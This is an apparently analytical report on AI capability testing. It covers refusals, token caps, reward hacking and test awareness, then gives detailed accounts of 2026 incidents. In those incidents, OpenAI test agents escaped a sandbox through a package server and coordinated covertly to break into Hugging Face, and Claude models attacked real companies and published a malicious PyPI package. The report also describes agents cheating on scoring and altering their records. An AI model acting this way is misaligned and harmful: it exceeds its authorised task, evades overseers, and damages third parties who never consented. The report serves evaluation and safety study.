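Suppose that, before testing, the chance that a model has a capability (*q*) is 0.5. If the test has a 0.9 chance of revealing the capability when it is present (*s*), the model failing the test lowers the chance that it has the capability to 9 per cent. If *s* is only 0.2, the chance is still 44 per cent. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is therefore strongest when nobody can estimate *s*. Evaluators cannot get that estimate from the failed test, so they have to work it out from what they know about how tests go wrong.

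### Refusals, tools and extra training

Mistaking refusals for inability can produce very large errors, as figures in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* suggest. OpenAI wrote a set of advanced hacking requests and measured how many its models would complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers to trusted defenders, completed 95 per cent. Anyone who took the general model's score as a measure of its ability would conclude that it had almost no hacking skill.

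Explicit refusals are easy to catch. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of the kind of break-in that companies commission to test their own security, reruns every clear refusal instead of counting it as a failure. There were only six in 648 runs of the stages in which a model writes or revises attack code. Refusals were an overwhelming problem in OpenAI's set of hacking tasks, however, so evaluators have to count them for each test.

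It is harder to be sure that a model supposedly free of safeguards really has none. Bowen and colleagues noted that Meta had tested Llama 3.1 "without guardrails" and that the model kept refusing. In their own experiment in early 2025, they gave OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o multiple-choice chemistry questions that rarely trigger refusals, and both got 70 to 75 per cent right. When they rewrote some of the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with 10 to 15 per cent. An evaluator who had used only the dangerous versions would have judged o1 far less capable in chemistry than GPT-4o.

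Poor prompts and missing tools led testers to underestimate GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. The model had exploited only 5 per cent of the memory flaws in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave it a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and returns the results of its actions. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on its first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

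Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might depend less on scaffolds, since companies would train them for this kind of work. But the set-up still mattered a great deal in 2025. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model on the same part. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable, but the gap was about ten times the improvement Anthropic measured in its next model, Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.24.

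The effect of extra training is harder to isolate. OpenAI's previous hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3 per cent of the advanced requests, against 95 per cent for its successor. OpenAI had trained the new model both to refuse less and to perform better on certain tasks, and the completion rate does not show how much each change contributed. Bowen and colleagues found that versions of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned to be purely helpful refused far less and kept their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which suggests this sort of training mostly uncovers knowledge a model already has.

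Fine-tuning works only where people can supply examples of the skill they want to see, such as attacks on known flaws. More effort will not remove this limit, because nobody can supply examples of an attack that nobody has thought of. Fine-tuning can also make the test itself more dangerous, as described below.

### Attempts and computing time

An evaluator who allows a model only one attempt will understate what a user who keeps trying can get from it. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

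McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect in recent models. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, and allowed up to 999 submissions in each run. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right or how well it had scored. In the other half, they told it only that its answer had been saved.

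Letting models submit answers repeatedly raised their scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. The models made 90% of the gain within 3 to 14 submissions. Feedback helped especially on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points if the model learned whether its answer was right and 9 points if it did not.

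Whether these gains should count depends on the danger being tested. Hackers can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again, so a test that allows many attempts and gives accurate feedback resembles their situation. Someone following a laboratory protocol may discover a mistake only weeks later, after using up the materials. A test that immediately corrects the model's biology answers could therefore exaggerate how much the model would help that person.

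Evaluators also limit how long a model may work, usually by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. Until late 2025, raising the cap rarely changed a result, because models lost track of long tasks or could not recover from mistakes. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true of hacking. AISI and the security company Irregular had each run their own private tasks with unusually high caps, and found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. Raising the cap from 10 million tokens to 50 million let the models solve about another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks.

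UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of token caps as a change in **time horizon**, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, here 80 per cent. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. On hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. The upward trend in horizons over the past year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher cap. A developer that tested only at the lower cap would underestimate both what its current model can do and how soon the next might cross a threshold.

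The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and serious attacks are likely to be long. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a cap below 30 million tokens, and AISI found that models were still completing more of its 32 steps as the cap rose towards 100 million.

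The effect is much smaller in some other fields. McFadyen and colleagues compared the cap that evaluators commonly use for each benchmark with a higher one:

| Benchmark | Common cap (tokens) | Highest cap tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
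| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gain in software engineering, where the table gives the top of the usual range, was small because evaluators already allow so many tokens that adding more helps little. In medicine, the models stopped improving within the usual cap, perhaps because they had no way to check their own answers. On the hacking tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those results are lower bounds.

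Cost is a weak reason to set a low token cap on short hacking tasks. A run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs of each of the 71 tasks in AISI's set would cost about $3,500 per model, which is trivial for a company deciding whether to release one. But AISI found that each doubling of the tokens adds only about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the cost rises steeply for the hardest tasks.

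### Broken, short and saturated tests

A model cannot get full marks if the answer key is wrong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests, warns about such errors and about rigid grading, such as rejecting a correct answer because it is in different units. As evidence of faulty questions, it cites several biology benchmarks on which successive models stopped improving well short of 100 per cent. Some tasks have no solution, including some in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark discussed below. Grading can also be too lenient and let a model pass by guessing, so these faults don't always produce an underestimate.

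A test's tasks can also be too short to show the full extent of a model's ability. The longest task in UK AISI's main hacking suite would take a person 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, even with the low cap of 2.5 million tokens, so UK AISI could not put a firm upper limit on their time horizons. The 14-hour horizon reported for the higher cap is longer than any task in the suite, so it is partly an extrapolation.

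A benchmark also stops distinguishing good models from better ones when their scores are close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how this misled people who compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. The April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks, but the difference hardly appeared in the scores because many of the benchmarks first used were nearly saturated. Newer, harder benchmarks revealed it. Some early tests had also used a previous version of Mythos Preview that really was about as good as GPT-5.5, so people were partly arguing about different models.

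### Models that cheat or notice the test

**Reward hacking**, which means getting a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend, can make a test overstate or understate what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model in the same set-up. In one task, the model exposed the hidden tests with code it included in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

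METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours at a 50 per cent success rate (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

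If a model cheats on a task that it could have solved honestly, counting the attempt as a failure hides an ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with engineering it didn't do, although finding a flaw in the test environment is some evidence of hacking skill. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research, relying on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI. That judgement may well be right, but METR's main test contributed little to it.

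METR also noticed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate for either. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly in it. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 demonstration that language models can underperform strategically, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real capability tests. Noticing a test can also affect a model's behaviour in different ways. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) gives examples in which a model suspected that a user was testing its compliance with the rules, and it refused a dangerous request in one run and answered it in another. The paper calls this combination rare. The evidence that some models recognise tests is much firmer than any estimate of how much this lowers their scores. METR warned that if future models show less misconduct, they may have learned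 to evade detection.

### What companies publish

Outsiders can seldom tell which of these problems affected a company's results. Critics also complain that companies publish high scores and conclude that a model is safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the company's four biology tests. OpenAI described its models as close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not say which results would have shown that o3 had reached that point. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently help people through the most difficult stages of making a weapon. The results it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but did not make clear which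 tests led to that conclusion.

McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its tests and its reasoning about each release, and Anthropic's promise to publish key information without sensitive details. Withholding sensitive details is reasonable, because a detailed question about a pathogen could help someone planning an attack, but that risk hardly justifies leaving out how many attempts the model had.

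STREAM is meant to make such omissions visible. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and its first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. A company that follows it has to specify the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods. It also has to explain how it checked the answer key, how many runs it did and how human experts performed, or why no human comparison was possible. It should state what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong, whether anyone seriously disagreed, and how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. If some of this is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

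Companies also have to state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates get 60 per cent. A lower score would rule out expert skill, and a higher one would mean that further tests are needed. Ho and Berg described the same pattern for biology tests in general. This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart, since *s* is high when a test is much easier than the harm it stands for, but it helps only with models weak enough to fail the test.

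*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent company reports with the STREAM standard. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all were weak on example test questions and elicitation conditions. Readers most need the elicitation conditions to judge whether a low score shows that a model lacks a capability. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government and institutes in several other countries similarly ask evaluators to specify the configuration they tested and report possible sources of error. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for accurately describing a bad test, though readers would at least be able to see that the test was bad.

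### Estimating the remaining gap

Evaluators who cannot find a model's upper limit can still estimate how much their test probably missed, for example by having independent teams test the same model. The gap between scores of 0.21 and 0.51 on RE-Bench was visible only because both Anthropic and METR had tested the model. Agreement between teams is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may lack the same tool. It is more persuasive if the teams built their tests separately, as AISI and Irregular did.

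Testers can also retry a sample of the failed tasks with stronger elicitation to estimate how many failures were due to the test. Retrying every task would be expensive and add more danger. Suppose a model fails 100 tasks, and a better scaffold and a higher cap let it solve 4 of a random 20. About a fifth of the failures were then probably due to the test, although the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. UK AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, includes such experiments in its guidance on automated tests.

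The shape of the results also helps. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast performance was still rising when a run reached its cap. If *y* is the success rate in percentage points, the rate of improvement is

(*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They described the remaining growth as weak if this was below one point. A model that reaches 60 per cent at 25 million tokens and 63 per cent at 50 million is still gaining 10 points per tenfold increase, so its evaluators stopped too early. AISI is using a similar check to work out the smallest cap that gives an informative result. A flat curve is less conclusive, because a time limit or a poor method of summarising earlier work can flatten it before the model has reached its real limit.

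AISI also wants to use runs with fewer tokens to predict the results of runs with more. In its example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. The success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so with 100 million tokens the model should succeed about 35 per cent of the time. The prediction fails if the gain per doubling changes, and evaluators cannot know where it will change without doing at least some of the larger runs.

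Forecasting from weaker models gives an independent check on test results. After testing GPT-5, METR predicted that further small improvements on it were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models replicating without permission. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, which was on the existing trend, and found no other change that would undermine the prediction. But that model was only a small step from GPT-5. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded AISI's trend for hacking. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that a dangerous ability may arrive at the same time as the lesser skills that were expected to come first.

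A trend in test scores is more useful for spotting a bad test than for judging a future model safe. If a new model scores well below the trend, evaluators should check for refusals, limits set too low and broken tasks before concluding that the model is weak. They can also look for individual tasks that an older model solved and the new one failed. Some of those failures will be genuine, since AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks.

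## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test using several of the methods for bringing out a model's full ability. It switched safeguards off, let many runs continue for days and launched tens of thousands of agents, which are separate running copies of a model with tools for acting on a computer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for information on how to get a passing mark.

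On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

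### The test and the models

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's version has 898 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target system. The instructions name one flaw and forbid any other route to the flag. Some tasks have no solution, and agents stuck on those were usually the first to look for a way to cheat.

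OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do at their best, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. It also left out the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that its customers' agents normally have. The sandbox was supposed to make up for these missing safeguards. It had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted on its research network. The server could reach the internet to fetch packages, so the agents' isolation depended on their being unable to use it for anything else.

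Two models took part in the attack, the commercial product GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and the company did not intend to release it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack.

### The signs in May and June

The first signs appeared while OpenAI was training its models. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that needed files on the internet, which it had no permission to reach. It tried to get through the package server and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating through the server. By 26 May, agents had found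 a way through the server to the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research run used login tokens exposed on the web to create a repository on Hugging Face.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May, including messages on the board and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the board or see why it mattered. Interrupting the training would have been expensive, but continuing it could reinforce this behavior, because training rewards whatever gets a task done. OpenAI later found that agents had earned rewards for probing the systems around them, and that they probed more often as one of the training runs went on. The research model therefore had some practice at getting around restrictions before its hacking test.

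On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

They already knew that agents meant to work alone were communicating, and that agents meant to stay in a sandbox were reaching beyond it. They had not found the administrator access, which other responders discovered on 5 July. The agents were going beyond their task, which was to exploit one flaw in one program, though this may have looked normal in a hacking test, where a good model is supposed to find its way through a network.

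OpenAI would probably have lost little by stopping the run on 27 June, because it could have repeated the run later and no launch of the research model depended on the result. A delay might have mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a week later OpenAI paused some of its tests for about two days to repair the server, which suggests that a short interruption was acceptable.

### The restart on 7 July

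The agents kept control of the package server until the volume of their activity brought it down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day, they blocked the routes the agents had used, told the server's maker, JFrog, about the flaw, and brought a rebuilt server online. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board.

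OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, knowing that agents in this same test had taken over a server connected to the internet. It repaired the server but did not change the models, which were still as persistent and as ready to collaborate. The team in May and the responders in June had each seen the message board, but the people in charge had not understood what it meant.

Instead of giving up the test or restarting it in full, OpenAI's staff could have first read what the agents had been writing to one another, because the company had preserved the old server's storage. They could also have restarted with a few agents and watched them. Either step would have delayed the results by days or weeks, which matters when a company is about to release a model but much less when it will never release the model.

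The repair worked for only a few hours after the restart. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the first successful contact with the outside internet to 00:06 on 8 July.

### The attack

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help in one part of the rebuilt server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Within hours, they had also worked out the flags for their tasks without solving the tasks. But some of them had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine their records to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They began looking for a way to meet this requirement or appear to have met it.

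OpenAI's version of the test had no second check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and nothing they took from Hugging Face could have raised their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI's shorter post mentions both motives. Keeping the solutions off the internet would not have stopped agents that were trying to find out how they were scored.

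On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public, and used it as a base. The next day, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens exposed online and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July, an agent obtained credentials from one of Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. The agents went from that first foothold to administrator access across several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours.

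Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. They usually joined anyway because they thought it would help the other agents. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

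The attack faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. The investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How OpenAI found out

Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI had switched off safeguards of this kind on the models that carried out the attack.

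OpenAI's hacking tests were still running on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. On 19 July, unusual activity involving the package server's credentials set off an alert. Over the next few hours, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Responders began shutting down ExploitGym that evening. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

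The activity that set off the alert was not part of the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to early signs. It had been monitoring agents' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in this test. It says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

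### What METR and Redwood found

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, which suggests that agents that had worked with the others for a while were very likely to follow them. That figure does not apply to the tens of thousands of agents in the whole test, most of which never used the board.

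The agents divided the work among themselves and appointed coordinators. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. The investigators believe the agents together reached several goals that one agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents also altered parts of their own records, but the investigators found only small alterations.

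The investigators worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI first gave them around 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts covering nearly all the agents that had used the main board. To check the coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

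The investigators could not read most of the transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. This used about $400,000 in computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had shut off access to it.

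OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. The investigators say that they took no payment and that, except where the text marks a removal, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while drafting and editing, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. More important for judging blame, the agreed scope excluded the training in May, the adequacy of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. The account of who knew what before the restart therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It is unflattering enough to the company to be credible, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of it.

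### The damage

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models, datasets or applications it hosts for the public, or with the software it distributes.

OpenAI later said in a fuller account that its agents had run commands on 41 Hugging Face server processes, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials for databases, cloud accounts and Hugging Face's internal messaging system. They had also changed a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service.

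According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, stored in five datasets. Hugging Face added in a later technical account, quoted on the link blog skybrian, that the only customer records the agents read were operational data related to search queries. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company found no bulk copying from its databases, and no changes to them, from the machines it examined. He rightly calls these findings bounded, because a lack of large-scale copying in the logs does not prove that the agents took nothing else.

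Fortune reported in July that OpenAI had also confirmed break-ins to four accounts on four public services. On Modal, the agents entered only through a customer's unprotected application, so Modal's own systems were not affected. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, but the company says the incident did not affect customer data or disrupt its products.

All of these statements come from companies that suffered or caused the damage, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess the damage themselves. If the statements are right, the harm was modest for an attack that reached so far, partly because the agents used their administrator access to another company's live systems mainly to search for clues about a test. Neither OpenAI's sandbox nor its staff would have stopped them from doing something worse with that access.

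### The 2023 argument after the break-in

In 2023, people defended ARC's testing of GPT-4 by pointing out that the model would soon be released and that many people were already using it. Neither point applies to the research model that did most of the damage in July, and the test was probably the most dangerous thing anyone did with that model.

In the notation of the simple comparison, the harm to expect from a capability that nobody recognises, *H*, was much smaller than for a model about to go on sale, though not zero, because a model can do damage inside a company, as Barnes had warned. The chance that a capable model causes an accident, *a′*, was much larger than the 1 per cent in the invented example. By 7 July, agents in this test had already taken over the server that stood between them and the internet. Both differences made the condition *a′* < *s·d·H*/*A* harder to meet.

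The best defence of the test is that its results would have helped OpenAI prepare for later models. A research model can show what the next product will be able to do, and the company was already developing Astra. But the results would still have helped if OpenAI had run the test a few weeks later in a better sandbox, so the risk of the July test should be judged against that alternative. The decision to restart looks poor even without hindsight about Hugging Face, because the takeover in June was already known.

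GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. It was a product, so the 2023 defence is somewhat persuasive, and OpenAI had good reason to find out what people might do with it. But customers do not get the version without safeguards or run the model alongside tens of thousands of other agents on a shared server.

The critics of 2023 were also wrong about some things. Dyingwithdignity1 had expected the same test on a truly dangerous model to be "game over". Hugging Face was able to shut the agents out and rebuild its systems, even though OpenAI's procedure was much less cautious than ARC's, in which a person read every command. The critics' worry about overseers was more accurate, although they had feared that people would not understand what a capable model was doing. The responders on 27 June understood a good deal of it but misjudged how serious it was.

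### A warning or a badly built sandbox

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and the investigation by Cotra, Wijk and Greenblatt gives good grounds for that view. The investigation's most worrying findings are about how the agents behaved together. They pursued shared projects for days, gave up their own tasks for the group, and joined an attack that many of them recognised as wrong. The investigators did not examine whether the same agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

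ExploitGym's scores would have shown none of this, because the test gives a mark only for retrieving a flag. An agent that failed an impossible task and then helped to take over another company's servers would have been scored as a failure. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that AI safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for hacking. An attack on live, defended systems is better evidence of that than a benchmark score.

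This knowledge should not count as a benefit of the test, because Hugging Face had not agreed to be the target and OpenAI could have learned much of this on 27 June, when the agents had already shown that they could organise themselves and get past their restrictions. Only the attack could show how they would do against another company's defences, but an evaluator can instead build a realistic copy of a company network, as UK AISI did for The Last Ones.

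The sandbox's design was partly to blame. Dubach considers explanations that look only at the model weak, because its tools, its credentials and the security around it also affect what happens. Until July, many research workloads at OpenAI shared the same login for the package server. The first message board required no hacking, because the agents' assigned access already let them write to the server. The server was also an obvious target for a hacking model, because every sandbox could reach it and it could reach the internet.

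OpenAI points out that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. This is a fair answer to the charge of carelessness in May, but a weaker one for July, because the company had just seen agents find an unknown flaw in the same server. A test of whether a model can discover new flaws should not depend on a single piece of software having none.

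## Accidents in tests connected to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in a package server before they could attack Hugging Face. In the other test accidents that came to light in 2026, the test environments were already connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. Most of these connections were mistakes, but UK AISI had allowed one on purpose.

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

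OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models broke into the live systems of three organisations. All six took place in test environments built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

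The models were working on capture-the-flag tasks set in fictional companies. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and put no limits on where they could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have internet access. Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring that it adds to its products, though the models had their usual safety training.

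In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment based on the models' written reasoning and on experiments in which it replayed parts of the runs. The assessment describes the models' behavior more fully and less favorably.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in four of the six runs. It failed to get the flag from its intended target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked that. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, since the names matched and it could reach the company's website from the exercise network. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account, and it gave up only after the company's system stopped responding.

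Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. To get the account it needed, it spent more than a thousand steps trying email providers and looking for a phone number and money to pay for one. Early on, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already run it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. The model never firmly concluded that its targets were real, and it was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

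An internal research model lost its target because the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. After many checks, the model wrongly concluded that the internet it could reach was a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, which it mistook for a target meant for another competitor. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

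In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among records that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable in January. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then got into a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. It continued until it ran out of tokens, and nearly always described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

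After this discovery, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It found no other case as serious. But the January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company had already made one large search for this kind of accident.

### How often a run ended in a break-in

The six runs in the July review amount to 1 in 23,501. That is about four times the 1 in 100,000 used as an illustration earlier. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, testing before a release typically takes at least thousands of runs, spread over several models. If every run carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one break-in over 10,000 runs would be

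1 − (1 − 1/23,501)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35 per cent.

But the runs were not independent. Four of the six used the same faulty scenario, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real one. In any run of that scenario, the model could end up at the real company if it got stuck.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 scenario in 100 has such a fault, and that each run of a faulty scenario has a 1 in 235 chance of a break-in. The average over all runs is still about 1 in 23,500. But an evaluator who picks one scenario and runs it 10,000 times now has only about a 1 per cent chance of any break-in. If the scenario has the fault, the evaluator should expect about 43 break-ins.

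Counting Anthropic's three incidents instead of its six runs gives a rate of 1 in 47,002, and about a 19 per cent chance of an incident over 10,000 runs. Three incidents are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 4 to 46 per cent.

The January run cannot be added as a seventh, because Anthropic has not said how many runs were in the set that its first search missed. Dividing seven by all 481 million transcripts gives about 1 in 69 million, but that total includes a lot of work in which nobody had asked a model to attack anything.

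None of these rates can be applied to other tests. Anthropic has not published the number of runs in which the connection was open, the instructions set no limits and the model could not reach its target. The rate among those runs was presumably much higher than 1 in 23,501, while in a properly sealed environment this kind of accident could not happen. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This suggests that evaluators' records can differ, though METR's scan was only a first look, and Anthropic's first look missed an incident.

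### Other developers' models

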